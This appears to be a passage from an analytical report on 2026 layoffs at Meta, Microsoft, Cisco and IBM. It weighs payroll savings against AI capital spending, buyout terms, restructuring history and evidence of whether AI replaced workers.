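Meta's June headcount still included about 8,000 people it had laid off in May, most of whom it expected to drop out of the figure by the end of September. Without these 8,000, headcount would have been about 67,500, which is 11,400 (14%) lower than at the end of 2025. The May layoffs account for 8,000 of that drop, and the other 3,400 came from the year's smaller cuts and from people who left and weren't replaced. Attrition probably contributed a good deal, because Meta also cancelled 6,000 openings.

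Meta's capital expenditure rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter, and the company raised the lower end of its forecast again, to $135 billion. The forecast is roughly double the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months to meet the forecast. Even the lower amount would be 40% more than it spent in the third quarter.

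### How the 2026 cuts compare with those of 2022 and 2023

Meta has made larger cuts without citing AI. It announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022 and another 10,000 in 2023, together about a quarter of its staff. Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency". *Mark Zuckerberg tries to reassure employees* (Barinka, 2023) reports that in June of that year, after the cuts, he was trying to convince employees that the company had an AI strategy.

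Gale's explanation for the 2026 layoffs resembles the earlier one. She called them part of a "continued effort" to run the company more efficiently, and Meta also wanted flatter teams in 2023. Meta might well have made some of the 2026 cuts even without AI spending.

Meta's revenue grew 33% in the first quarter of 2026, so weak sales can't explain the cuts. Over-hiring is a more plausible reason. Meta's adjusted June headcount of 67,500 is close to the 67,317 it employed at the end of 2023, so the company has reversed nearly all of its net hiring from 2024 and 2025. But headcount would have followed the same path if Meta had hired people for its older products, changed its priorities and then let them go to make room for AI.

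### What 8,000 jobs save

Press reports put the cost of all Meta's employees at about $27 billion a year, the figure Lair used to compare payroll with capital expenditure. This is almost certainly too low. Meta recorded $13.7 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026 alone:

$13.7 billion × 2 = $27.4 billion a year

Shares alone therefore cost as much as the supposed total, averaging about $350,000 a year per employee. If salary, bonuses and benefits add another $200,000, which is only an assumption, the average rises to $550,000 and the total to about $43 billion.

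The people Meta laid off probably cost less than the average, because a few AI researchers with enormous pay raise that average. Mahaney's $375,000 per job is a reasonable lower figure. The table uses both this figure and the average, and compares the savings with the latest forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion. Its last row shows a cut of a quarter of the workforce, roughly the scale that one Meta executive projected during planning.

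| Jobs | Saving at $375,000 each | Saving at $550,000 each | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 laid off in May | $3.0 billion | $4.4 billion | 2–3% |
| Those 8,000 and the 6,000 cancelled openings | $5.3 billion | $7.7 billion | 4–6% |
| 19,500, a quarter of staff | $7.3 billion | $10.7 billion | 5–8% |

A year of savings from the May layoffs would pay for eight to twelve days of capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate. Severance cost $1.18 billion, or nearly $150,000 per person, and uses up between a quarter and two-fifths of the first year's savings.

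Meta spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Stopping the buybacks therefore freed at least five times as much in six months as the layoffs save in a year. Meta also raised $24.9 billion of debt in the second quarter and held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

Meta could have afforded to keep the 8,000 employees. The cuts do help to "offset" its investments, as Gale said, but only by a small amount, and other costs can easily exceed the savings. A settlement with US states over social media and teenagers' mental health cost the company $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua. That is more than two years of savings from the cuts, even on the higher estimate.

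### Pay for AI researchers

People familiar with the planning told Reuters that Meta intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, TechSpot reported.

Meta had been recruiting aggressively since 2025, when it hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers within months and some offers reached $100 million in total compensation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by HR Dive. At Mahaney's rate, one $100 million package would equal a year's savings from about 270 job cuts, although Meta would probably pay it out over several years.

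Meta's share-based pay rose 52% in the first half of 2026, from $9.0 billion to $13.7 billion, while headcount in June was 1% lower than a year earlier. The $4.7 billion increase is more than the May layoffs are likely to save in a full year. Pay for AI researchers may not account for all of it, since Meta could also have given more shares to other employees. But in October 2025 the company named AI talent as one reason its pay costs would rise in 2026. It also plans to create a new class of shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees.

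Meta is spending more on a shrinking workforce, which is good evidence of reorganisation. But working on AI has not guaranteed a job at Meta, which cut about 600 roles from its AI division in 2025, the same year as its hiring spree, according to Condia's *Meta’s $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead*.

### Project OT: a plan for teams 60% smaller

The May layoffs were the first half of a larger plan. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, describes how Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan, called Project OT (Organisation Transformation), in Hawaii in January. AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by small groups of people. Executives explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% through cuts in May and November. One human-resources executive expected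 the layoffs to equal or exceed those of 2022 and 2023.

Meta confirmed that the project existed. But according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company told Reuters that it never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce, that the scenarios excluded several major units, and that moving people to other jobs was always an option. Gergely guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30% to 40% of all staff. The executive's projection of about a quarter or more has better support, since Reuters saw it in an internal document.

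A team that shrinks by 60% keeps 40% of its people. To produce as much as before, each of them would have to do two and a half times as much work:

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, an increase of 150%

Meta's internal figures gave conflicting evidence on whether AI could deliver that. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that code changes to the company's internal software platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year. The number of new or improved features that reached users had risen only 36%. An executive looking at the amount of code could have concluded that AI was already productive enough for the plan, but the increase in features, which is closer to what the company needs from its engineers, was far too small.

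Still, the 36% increase is well above the 11% that the remaining employees would need to make up for a 10% layoff, so AI may have replaced some of the people dismissed in May. The figures don't prove this, because features vary in size and AI may not have caused the whole increase. The extra code also created work, as major technical and security incidents rose 40% and employees spent 70% more time dealing with them.

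Zuckerberg stopped planning for the November cuts on the night of 19 May, hours before the first round. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) says that Meta gave up the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology failed to deliver, but notes that Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Possible reasons include disappointing AI agents, investors' questions about the company's spending, and a revolt among employees.

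Many employees were angry about software that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements on work computers in the United States. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, and staff feared that they were training their replacements. Favourable answers in an internal survey of staff sentiment fell from 74% to 55%. Amazon workers had voiced the same fear without much evidence, but Meta's planning documents show that executives wanted AI to take over a large part of employees' work.

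### What AI does at Meta now and what Zuckerberg expects

Zuckerberg has mostly talked about what AI will do in the future. Before the layoffs, he predicted that 2026 would be "the year that AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work". In July he told employees that AI agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had anticipated, and that he expected improvement within three to six months. By then Meta had laid off 8,000 people under a plan that depended on those agents. At least for the jobs that Meta didn't cut simply to save money, it is more accurate to say that Meta expected AI to replace the workers than that AI had already replaced them.

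In 2025 Meta tested five small teams, or "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer who used AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks. By June 2026 at least 11 units had adopted pods, usually of three to five people who all had the title "builder". In the related "village" model, a senior leader oversees 30 to 50 employees, and the person running each pod has no formal management authority. These changes show that Meta has reorganised its work around AI, but a small team may just be doing less or leaving some of its old work to others.

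Meta has since reversed parts of the overhaul. It paused the tracking software and let some engineers return from Applied AI Engineering to their old teams. In September it asked some employees in its Applied AI division to become managers again, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). In June, hackers used Meta's AI tool for customer support to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant page from the Obama White House.

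The improvement Zuckerberg predicted in July should arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. When Meta published its third-quarter results in October, he said its investments were "paying off", but he was talking about the business as a whole. The features Meta's smaller teams release and the number of engineers it hires back would be better evidence of whether AI agents can now do the work of the people it dismissed.

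## Microsoft: voluntary buyouts and cuts at Xbox

Microsoft made a large part of its 2026 job reductions through voluntary departures. It offered early retirement to about 8,750 American employees in April, and in October it offered 60,000 people in four countries a payment to leave. It also cut about 4,800 jobs in July, many in its Xbox games business. Microsoft's executives say AI did not replace the people they cut, whereas Meta's had planned for AI to take over much of their employees' work. Falling revenue is a simpler explanation for the Xbox cuts.

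### The spring retirement offer

On 23 April, Microsoft told its American staff that about 7% of them, an estimated 8,750 people, could take voluntary retirement. The estimate is based on the 125,000 people Microsoft employed in the United States in June 2025. The company had never offered buyouts on this scale, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026).

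Employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70, so a 50-year-old who had joined at 30 was just eligible. The offer excluded the most senior staff and people on sales incentive plans. *Microsoft's voluntary retirement program* (2026), a guide by the financial-planning firm Avier Advisors, sets out the pay formula. Employees in the upper eligible grades received two weeks' base pay for every six months of service, and those in lower grades received one week. Everyone got at least eight weeks and at most 39. An employee with nine years of service would therefore receive 36 weeks' pay in the upper grades and 18 in the lower ones.

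Health insurance probably mattered as much as the cash, because Americans generally can't get Medicare, the public scheme, until 65. Volunteers could stay on Microsoft's plan for up to five years, with the first year free, whereas in a normal layoff Microsoft had paid for up to six months of coverage. Unvested shares kept vesting for six months, or longer for some long-serving staff, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*.

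More than 30% of eligible employees accepted the buyout, according to *The latest in our company transformation*, a July memo from Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of human resources. That is at least 2,600 people, and Millward (2026) puts the number at around 3,000 in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*. Microsoft had expected a charge of $900 million but reported in July that the programme had cost less (Microsoft, 2026). Each departure therefore cost at most about $340,000, which could still be more than twice what Meta paid per person in severance. Microsoft would need roughly a year of savings to recover $340,000 per departure.

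Layoff trackers can easily miss employees who took the buyout, since US law doesn't require a WARN notice for voluntary departures. Challenger may have overcounted them by including everyone eligible, about three times as many people as left. Microsoft's latest annual headcount, as of 30 June, still includes those who left because their last working day was 1 July.

Leaving out the spring volunteers makes the drop in Microsoft's job cuts from 2025 to 2026 look larger. The company cut about 9,000 jobs in July 2025 and 4,800 in July 2026, a fall of almost half. Adding the volunteers brings the 2026 figure to between 7,400 and 7,800, only 13% to 18% lower than the year before. *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy* (Barth, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that the retirements reduced the number of layoffs Microsoft needed. The same report put the coming layoffs at about 2.5% of staff,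 or 5,500 people. TradingPlatforms listed the same number for Microsoft in early July, so it may have counted the reported plan instead of the final figure.

### The October offer to 60,000 people

Microsoft made its second buyout offer on 26 October, to about 27% of its workforce. The offer covered employees up to vice president on participating teams in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. Volunteers in the United States would get at least eight weeks' pay, plus continued share vesting and health care (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). They would leave on 31 December. British staff had until 9 December to decide (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*).

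Far fewer than the 60,000 eligible employees are likely to leave. *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) reports that the company expected under 5% to accept, or fewer than 3,000 people, according to a spokesperson. Millward estimated 18,000 by applying the spring acceptance rate. That is probably far too high, because the spring offer had better terms and went to people who were often close to retirement, whereas many of those eligible in October would have to find another job. Challenger evidently did not count all 60,000 as job cuts, since its technology total for October was 5,576.

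The choice of teams doesn't fit a plan to replace people with AI. The offer reportedly covered finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows and devices, but also the teams that build Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It excluded marketing, where companies commonly use generative AI, as well as security and the commercial business. A voluntary offer is also a clumsy way to replace people, because employees decide who goes, and those who leave might include engineers whose work AI can't do.

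### Why Microsoft cut Xbox

Microsoft announced the July cuts on the 6th. Profit's *Microsoft to cut 4,800 jobs as Xbox overhaul hits 3,200 roles* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says 3,200 of the 4,800 jobs were in gaming. Half of the affected gaming employees lost their jobs that day, and the rest were to follow. Nusca's *Microsoft's Xbox will cut 3,200 jobs and divest five studios* (2026) places most of the other cuts in commercial sales.

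The total is slightly uncertain. Coleman wrote that Microsoft was eliminating about 4,800 roles "today", but only 1,600 people at Xbox were losing their jobs that day. If her memo is taken literally, the later 1,600 Xbox cuts would be additional, bringing the total to 6,400. Reuters and Fortune both include them in the 4,800, which is probably right.

Xbox had serious problems of its own. Microsoft completed its purchase of Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, for about $75 billion in October 2023. Xbox still trails Sony and Nintendo, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft to cut 4,800 jobs, overhaul Xbox unit* (2026). Its revenue from content and services, such as games and subscriptions, then began to fall. Microsoft (2026) reported a 5% decline from a year earlier for the last quarter of 2025. The decline was 5% again in January to March and 10% in April to June.

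Asha Sharma, who took over Xbox earlier in the year, wrote in a memo that "our business today is not healthy," according to ABC News' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026). She said Xbox's profit margins were three to ten times lower than those of comparable businesses. If a competitor keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, Xbox would keep between three and ten. Small (2026) reports in *Microsoft Is Eliminating 4,800 Jobs* that Xbox's subscription service had also fallen well short of expectations, and puts the job cuts at roughly 20% of Xbox staff by mid-2027.

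Microsoft's other changes at Xbox also look like an attempt to fix a weak business. It plans to halve spending on outside vendors and limit management to five layers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft restructures workforce* (2026). It is also giving up several studios, including Double Fine and Ninja Theory. If AI had let Microsoft make games with far fewer people, the company would have had a reason to keep the studios and shrink their teams.

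AI may still have hurt Xbox indirectly. Jamaica Gleaner's *Microsoft cutting 4,800 jobs* (2026) reports that Sharma's memo mentioned a severe "hardware crisis" in the industry. If expensive memory chips are part of that crisis, AI demand has contributed to it, because data centres compete with consoles for the chips. Microsoft might also have tolerated low margins at Xbox for longer if AI infrastructure had not been raising its costs, which would make funding AI a secondary reason for the cuts. But a business with shrinking revenue after a $75 billion acquisition would have faced cuts anyway, and there is little evidence that AI replaced the workers. AI washing doesn't apply, because Microsoft did not blame AI.

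### Commercial sales and LinkedIn

The July cuts in the commercial business are more clearly connected to AI. Coleman linked them to the Frontier Company, a $2.5 billion initiative that Microsoft had announced four days earlier. It places engineers with customers to help them build AI systems, and its 6,000 or more people come mainly from existing teams. Microsoft was therefore reorganising, cutting some sales and consulting jobs while expanding another way of serving the same customers. Coleman also wrote that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, but she did not say how many of them went to work on AI.

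LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, made separate cuts in May. Its revenue rose 12% in April to June, so the explanation for the Xbox cuts doesn't apply. LinkedIn could have cut jobs to free up money, reorganise or replace workers, and the revenue growth doesn't show which.

### Headcount fell while spending rose by two-thirds

The next table compares Microsoft's last two financial years, which end on 30 June. The staff figures come from its annual reports, as summarised in GeekWire's *Microsoft cut product R&D jobs, added operations roles over the past year* (2025) and *Microsoft product R&D jobs decline for second straight year, new filing shows*. The 2025 capital expenditure figure is the sum of the amounts Microsoft reported each quarter, and the 2026 figure comes from Herrera.

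| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product research and development | 80,000 | 77,000 | −3,000 |
| Operations | 89,000 | 89,000 | 0 |
| Sales and marketing | 44,000 | 43,000 | −1,000 |
| General and administrative | 15,000 | 14,000 | −1,000 |
| **Total headcount** | **228,000** | **223,000** | **−5,000 (−2%)** |
| In the United States | 125,000 | 121,000 | −4,000 |
| Revenue | $281.7 billion | $331.8 billion | +18% |
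| Capital expenditure | about $88 billion | $145.3 billion | +65% |

This was Microsoft's first annual fall in headcount since 2016. The decline includes the roughly 9,000 job cuts of July 2025 but none of the departures of July 2026. If all 9,000 left during the year, Microsoft must have hired about 4,000 more people than resigned or retired. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," the economist Joseph Phillips of Seattle University told John. Phillips pointed out that the company had only about 144,000 employees in 2019. It has kept most of its growth since then despite several rounds of layoffs. Some of that growth came from buying companies such as Activision.

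Revenue per employee rose a good deal, but by less than one published comparison implies. Millward cites a report by the bank KeyBanc that put it at $1.5 million, up from $1.1 million a year earlier. The annual reports give about $1.24 million for the earlier year:

$281.7 billion ÷ 228,000 = $1.24 million

$331.8 billion ÷ 223,000 = $1.49 million

The increase is therefore about 20%, not 36%. Much of Microsoft's growth came from renting out computing power, which depends more on chips than on extra staff. Revenue from its cloud platform, Azure, grew 43% in April to June. So higher revenue per employee is weak evidence that AI was doing employees' work.

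### What executives said about AI and staffing

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a Meta conference in April 2025 that AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. The share is probably much higher now, since GeekWire describes AI coding tools as a standard part of how Microsoft builds software.

Even so, 30% of the code is not 30% of an engineer's job. Suppose that engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, and the rest on design, testing and meetings. If AI writes 30% of the code and nobody needs to check it, the time saved is:

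40% × 30% = 12%

Checking the code would reduce the time AI saves. But Microsoft's research and development staff shrank by only about 4% in fiscal 2026, so AI could still have saved enough time to cover the loss, and it is plausible that it replaced some of those workers. However, a company can also use the time to build more software, and GeekWire notes that AI tools often increase the amount of work teams take on.

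Nadella said on the BG2 podcast in autumn 2025 that Microsoft's headcount would grow again, with AI giving each person more "leverage". But by the following spring headcount was lower than a year earlier, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors that it would keep falling in the year to June 2027.

Coleman gave the most direct denial in her July memo, writing that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI". She added that some everyday tasks "can now be automated". These statements are compatible because automating a few tasks rarely removes a whole job. Her denial covers only the July cuts and only replacement, so it doesn't rule out cuts made to fund AI spending or in anticipation of AI's effects. As with Amazon, the denial is slightly easier to believe because Microsoft sells AI tools. Her October message about the voluntary offer did not mention AI.

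### What the buyouts save

The table uses the same range of $250,000 to $400,000 per employee as the estimate for the largest companies. It assumes 3,000 people accept the October offer, the most Microsoft expects, and the company fills none of the vacated jobs.

| Departures | People | Saving a year | Share of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring retirements | 3,000 | $0.8–1.2 billion | 0.5–0.8% |
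| July cuts | 4,800 | $1.2–1.9 billion | 0.8–1.3% |
| October offer | 3,000 | $0.8–1.2 billion | 0.5–0.8% |
| **Total** | **10,800** | **$2.7–4.3 billion** | **1.9–3.0%** |

Microsoft did not need these savings to build data centres. It paid shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and share buybacks from April to June, more than twice what all three rounds would save in a year.

The best-supported explanation for the two buyouts is still that Microsoft wants to protect its profit margins as it spends on AI. KeyBanc interpreted the October offer this way, and *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as an attempt to control labour costs without layoffs. Microsoft warns in its annual report that it is investing in AI "in advance of fully developed revenue streams", so it has a reason to hold down other costs until the revenue arrives.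 Hood also attributed a 10% rise in operating expenses partly to computing capacity for research and development, the department that lost the most people.

The October offer was also partly a reorganisation, since Microsoft chose the eligible teams based on each business's needs and said it wanted "the right talent in the right places". There is less evidence that Microsoft is reducing its workforce because it expects AI to let fewer people do the same work. Hood's forecast of a smaller workforce could reflect that expectation, but rising data-centre costs would be enough to explain it.

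## Cisco: 4,000 job cuts at a company that restructures often

Cisco, which makes networking equipment for offices and data centres, had record sales when it announced nearly 4,000 job cuts in May 2026. It spends little on data centres compared with Microsoft or Meta, and sells chips, switches and optical parts to companies that are building them. Cisco said it was moving resources to its fastest-growing products, which would make the cuts a reorganisation. It has restructured every few years since 2011, so its past cuts give a rough idea of how many jobs it would have cut without AI.

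### The announcement of 13 May

Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, told staff in an email that the company would cut fewer than 4,000 jobs, or less than 5% of its workforce, and that most notices would go out from the following day (Cisco, 2026). Cisco expects to spend up to $1 billion on the restructuring, with $450 million charged in the quarter to July and the rest in the next financial year (*Q3FY26 Prepared Remarks*, 2026). That is about $250,000 per job if Cisco spends the full amount, compared with nearly $150,000 at Meta.

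Robbins wrote that the winners of the AI era would need "the discipline to continuously shift investment" towards the areas with the strongest demand. He did not tell employees that AI could do their work. Fortune (2026) likewise describes the cuts as a shift of investment, not as AI directly replacing workers. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Cisco CEO warns workers who worry about change* that Robbins urged other business leaders in September not to treat AI as a "cost-reduction efficiency play".

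On the day it announced the job cuts, Cisco (2026) reported record revenue of $15.8 billion for the quarter to 25 April, up 12% from a year earlier. AI infrastructure orders from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, had more than tripled to $1.9 billion. Cisco raised its forecast for these orders from $5 billion to $9 billion for the financial year ending in July. But it expected only about $4 billion of AI revenue from these customers that year, around 6% of its total revenue, because orders take time to become sales.

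Cisco's shares rose nearly 16% in after-hours trading that evening and were up as much as 20% before the market opened the next day, according to the financial-news site Parameter. Cisco had also forecast revenue of at least $16.7 billion for the next quarter, when analysts had expected $15.8 billion, so the job cuts were probably not the main reason for the rise. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the layoffs.

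### Which products and teams gain or lose

Robbins said Cisco would invest more in chips, optics, security and employees' use of AI. Cisco's sales help explain the investment in chips and optics. The table shows revenue for the quarter to April.

| Product group | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | $8.8 billion | +25% |
| Services | $3.7 billion | −1% |
| Security | $2.0 billion | 0% |
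| Collaboration (Webex and meeting-room devices) | $1.0 billion | −1% |
| Observability (software that monitors computer systems) | $0.3 billion | +3% |

Networking accounted for all of Cisco's growth. The networking group includes Silicon One, Cisco's own line of networking chips, and Acacia, which makes parts that send data through optical fibre. Acacia took more than $1 billion in orders in the quarter, and Cisco expected Acacia's business to more than triple over the financial year.

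Revenue in Cisco's security division was flat because sales of newer products were growing while sales of older ones declined, and because customers of Splunk, a software company Cisco bought in 2024, were moving to cloud subscriptions. A reorganisation in such a division can be hard to see from outside. Cisco could, for example, dismiss 300 people who maintain the older products and hire 300 for the newer ones without changing the division's size. The people dismissed might not have the skills for the new jobs.

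Cisco didn't say which teams would shrink, but its WARN notices list the titles of some of the jobs being cut. Nearly 100 of the 471 jobs listed were in software engineering, according to *Cisco To Lay Off 471 Workers In California, Software Engineers Hit Hardest* (Kovar, 2026). The notices cover only about 12% of the planned cuts and don't show whether the engineers worked on declining products.

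Cisco is due to lay off a further 182 employees in San Jose and Milpitas on 19 January 2027. They include directors of software engineering and product management, a vice president of engineering and a vice president of supply chain, according to *Cisco To Cut Another 182 Jobs In California Amid Surging AI-Driven Revenue* (Narcisi, 2026). Cisco's revenue was growing even faster than before, rising 24% in the quarter to October.

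Cisco probably had only two rounds of job cuts in 2026, although Narcisi calls these cuts the third. The 471 Californians in the June notices had been due to hear about their layoffs on 14 May, the day Cisco began notifying staff under the May plan. The January cuts could also belong to that plan, since its costs run into the financial year that ends in July 2027. A Cisco spokesperson quoted in CBINEWS's *思科2026年第三轮裁员* (2026), a Chinese trade report, said the latest restructuring affected less than 1% of staff. If that restructuring is separate from the May plan, Cisco's announced cuts for the year could reach about 4,800.

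Neither Robbins's email nor the remarks to investors gives a figure for new hiring, so it is hard to check how much of the plan is reorganisation. Some employees may move to other jobs inside Cisco, because the company offers to help them look for both internal and external posts. Cisco can also gain new skills by buying companies. *Inside Cisco's AI Pivot* (Narcisi, 2026) lists two acquisitions in 2026 and a third planned, all aimed at AI agents and security.

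Cisco's accounts for the nine months before the announcement offer only limited evidence that the company was moving money towards engineering. Research and development spending rose 3%, or $212 million, while sales and marketing spending rose 6%, or $459 million. Administrative spending fell 9%. If the restructuring does what Robbins described, research spending should grow faster than sales spending in the year to July 2027.

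### Savings and AI tools as other explanations

Mark Patterson, Cisco's finance chief, told analysts that "this was really not a savings-driven restructure", CFO Dive reported. Cisco's cash flow supports him, as the company did not need to cut payroll to pay for AI. In the nine months to April, its operations brought in $8.8 billion. It spent only $1.0 billion of that on property and equipment, and paid shareholders $9.5 billion in dividends and buybacks.

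The savings are still large relative to Cisco's small capital expenditure. At $250,000 per job, the lower figure used for the largest companies, Cisco would save about $1 billion a year. That would cover roughly three-quarters of its capital expenditure, whereas the savings from Meta's May layoffs would cover 2% to 3% of Meta's. Cisco's savings would cover the cost of the restructuring in about a year.

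Cisco also had a reason to protect its profits. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products and services, had fallen from 68.6% to 66.0% in a year. Patterson attributed the decline in product margins mainly to higher memory prices and a less profitable mix of products. The lower margin cost Cisco about:

2.6% × $15.8 billion = $0.4 billion a quarter, or $1.6 billion a year

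Saving $1 billion on payroll would offset more than half of that. Robbins also told staff that the "hard decisions" included how Cisco's "cost structure reflects the opportunity in front of us". Patterson is probably right that savings weren't the main purpose, but they would be useful.

There is less evidence that AI is replacing Cisco's workers. Robbins told investors that nearly all employees used CIRCUIT, Cisco's internal AI assistant, and that it handled more than 8 million interactions a quarter. Cisco employed 86,200 people in July 2025, so that is about 93 interactions each per quarter, or one or two per working day. Some may save hours of work, but the average is low for a tool that is supposed to be doing people's jobs.

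Coding tools are a more plausible replacement for some of the software engineers. Cisco's engineers had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, since its early days, but the company only made it available to the whole product organisation in the week it announced the layoffs. Cisco has not said that any of the cuts depended on this wider use, but any that did were made in anticipation of what Codex would do.

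### Thirteen years of restructuring before AI

The following table lists Cisco's main restructurings since 2011, with the company's own estimates of their size.

| Announced | Share of staff | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 9% | Simplify the company and lower costs |
| August 2013 | 5% | Move resources to growing businesses |
| August 2014 | 8% | Invest in cloud, software and security |
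| August 2016 | 7% | Invest in security, connected devices and cloud |
| August 2020 | No figure given | Lower costs and invest in priority areas |
| November 2022 | 5% | Rebalance the organisation and invest in priority areas |
| February 2024 | 5% | Realign the organisation and invest in priority areas |
| August 2024 | 7% | Invest in growth areas, including AI and cybersecurity |
| May 2026 | Less than 5% | Invest in chips, optics, security and AI |

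Almost every time, Cisco said it was cutting jobs in some areas to spend more in others. The products it wanted to invest in changed from cloud software to connected devices and then to AI, which it first included in August 2024. Before that, Cisco announced four cuts of between 5% and 7%, two larger ones, and the 2020 plan, for which it gave no percentage.

The earlier cuts allow a rough estimate of what Cisco would have done in 2026 without AI. The six with a published size add up to 39% of staff over the 13 years from July 2011 to August 2024. Another 21 months, or 1.75 years, passed before the May 2026 announcement:

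39% ÷ 13 years = 3% a year

3% × 1.75 years = 5.25% of staff

5.25% × 86,200 employees = about 4,500 jobs

At its old pace, Cisco would have cut about 4,500 jobs by May 2026, more than it announced. The estimate depends on the period used, because the cuts of 2011 and 2014 were unusually large. Using only the eight years from August 2016 to August 2024 lowers the pace to about 2.1% a year, or around 3,200 jobs. On either estimate, at least four-fifths of the May cuts would probably have happened anyway.

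The best objection to this estimate is that Cisco was doing much better in 2026. When it announced the August 2024 cuts, its quarterly revenue had just fallen 10%, according to SecurityWeek. In 2026 its revenue was growing by 12%, and a company growing that fast might normally be expected to keep its staff, so AI could explain the cuts. But Cisco had also announced a 5% job cut in November 2022, when its revenue was rising by about 6%.

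AI may even have saved jobs at Cisco, because without the hyperscalers' orders the company would have grown more slowly and might have cut more people, as it did in August 2024. AI probably had more influence on which jobs Cisco cut in 2026 than on how many. If demand for AI networking hadn't made other work more profitable, an engineer on an older product might have kept her job and someone on another team might have lost theirs instead.

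Robbins's reference to the AI era is weak evidence that AI caused additional layoffs, because Cisco made cuts of similar size when it was investing in cloud software. His explanation could still be true, since Cisco can restructure every two or three years and have a real reason each time.

### Headcount after repeated cuts

Repeated cuts did not make Cisco much smaller. The table uses year-end headcounts from Stock Analysis' *Cisco Systems Employees*.

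| End of July | Headcount | Change in the year | Cuts announced during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 83,300 | +3,800 | None of the main rounds |
| 2023 | 84,900 | +1,600 | 5% in November 2022 |
| 2024 | 90,400 | +5,500 | 5% in February 2024 |
| 2025 | 86,200 | −4,200 | 7% in August 2024 |

The three rounds between 2022 and 2024 add up to about 14,700 jobs, if each percentage applies to the latest year-end headcount. Yet Cisco employed 2,900 more people in July 2025 than in July 2022. If it carried out all the cuts, it must have added about 17,600 people beyond those needed to replace employees who left on their own:

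14,700 + 2,900 = 17,600

Splunk accounts for a large part of that. Cisco completed the purchase in March 2024, adding roughly 7,000 employees. The other 10,600 or so probably came mainly from ordinary hiring. Without Splunk, headcount would probably have fallen slightly in the year to July 2024 instead of rising by 5,500.

The longer record looks similar. Cisco had 71,825 employees in 2011, according to TickerLeague, and 20% more in 2025, despite announcing cuts equal to 46% of its staff in between. It has replaced part of its workforce every few years through dismissals, hiring and acquisitions, while growing slowly overall.

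If Cisco carries out the May 2026 plan in full and hires only enough people to replace those who resign, its headcount will fall to about 82,200. That would be slightly below its July 2022 headcount but above the 79,500 of July 2021. Revenue per employee probably rose in the year to July 2026, since Cisco (2026) reported that revenue grew 12% to $63.3 billion. As at Microsoft, such a rise would be weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because selling more equipment to a few very large customers doesn't require many extra staff.

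## IBM: automated office work and changes in hiring

IBM, which sells business software, consulting and mainframe computers, provides the longest test of whether AI can replace office workers. In May 2023, about 26,000 IBM employees worked in back-office departments such as human resources, where they didn't deal with customers. The chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that month that he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them within five years, which would be about 7,800 jobs by May 2028. At the time, employers hardly ever cited AI as a reason for job cuts.

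IBM planned to suspend or slow hiring for jobs that it thought AI would be able to do in the coming years. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

Two years later, Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had replaced the work of "a couple hundred" human-resources employees, according to the extract in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. At an even pace, the forecast would have meant many more by then:

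7,800 × 2 ÷ 5 = about 3,100 jobs

The HR jobs were a small fraction of that. But the forecast also covered other back-office departments, and IBM's published staff figures don't show how those have changed. The company may therefore be closer to Krishna's 30% than the HR number suggests.

### How the HR software works

IBM employees type HR requests into a chat with software called AskHR, which either completes them or leaves them to HR staff. *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) reported that AskHR completes 94% of routine HR tasks, such as providing pay statements. In 2023, Krishna also expected software to write employment verification letters and process transfers between departments. He thought it probably wouldn't take over work such as evaluating the workforce's make-up and productivity, according to ChannelNews' *IBM CEO Spills Plans To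 Automate One-Third Of Workforce*.

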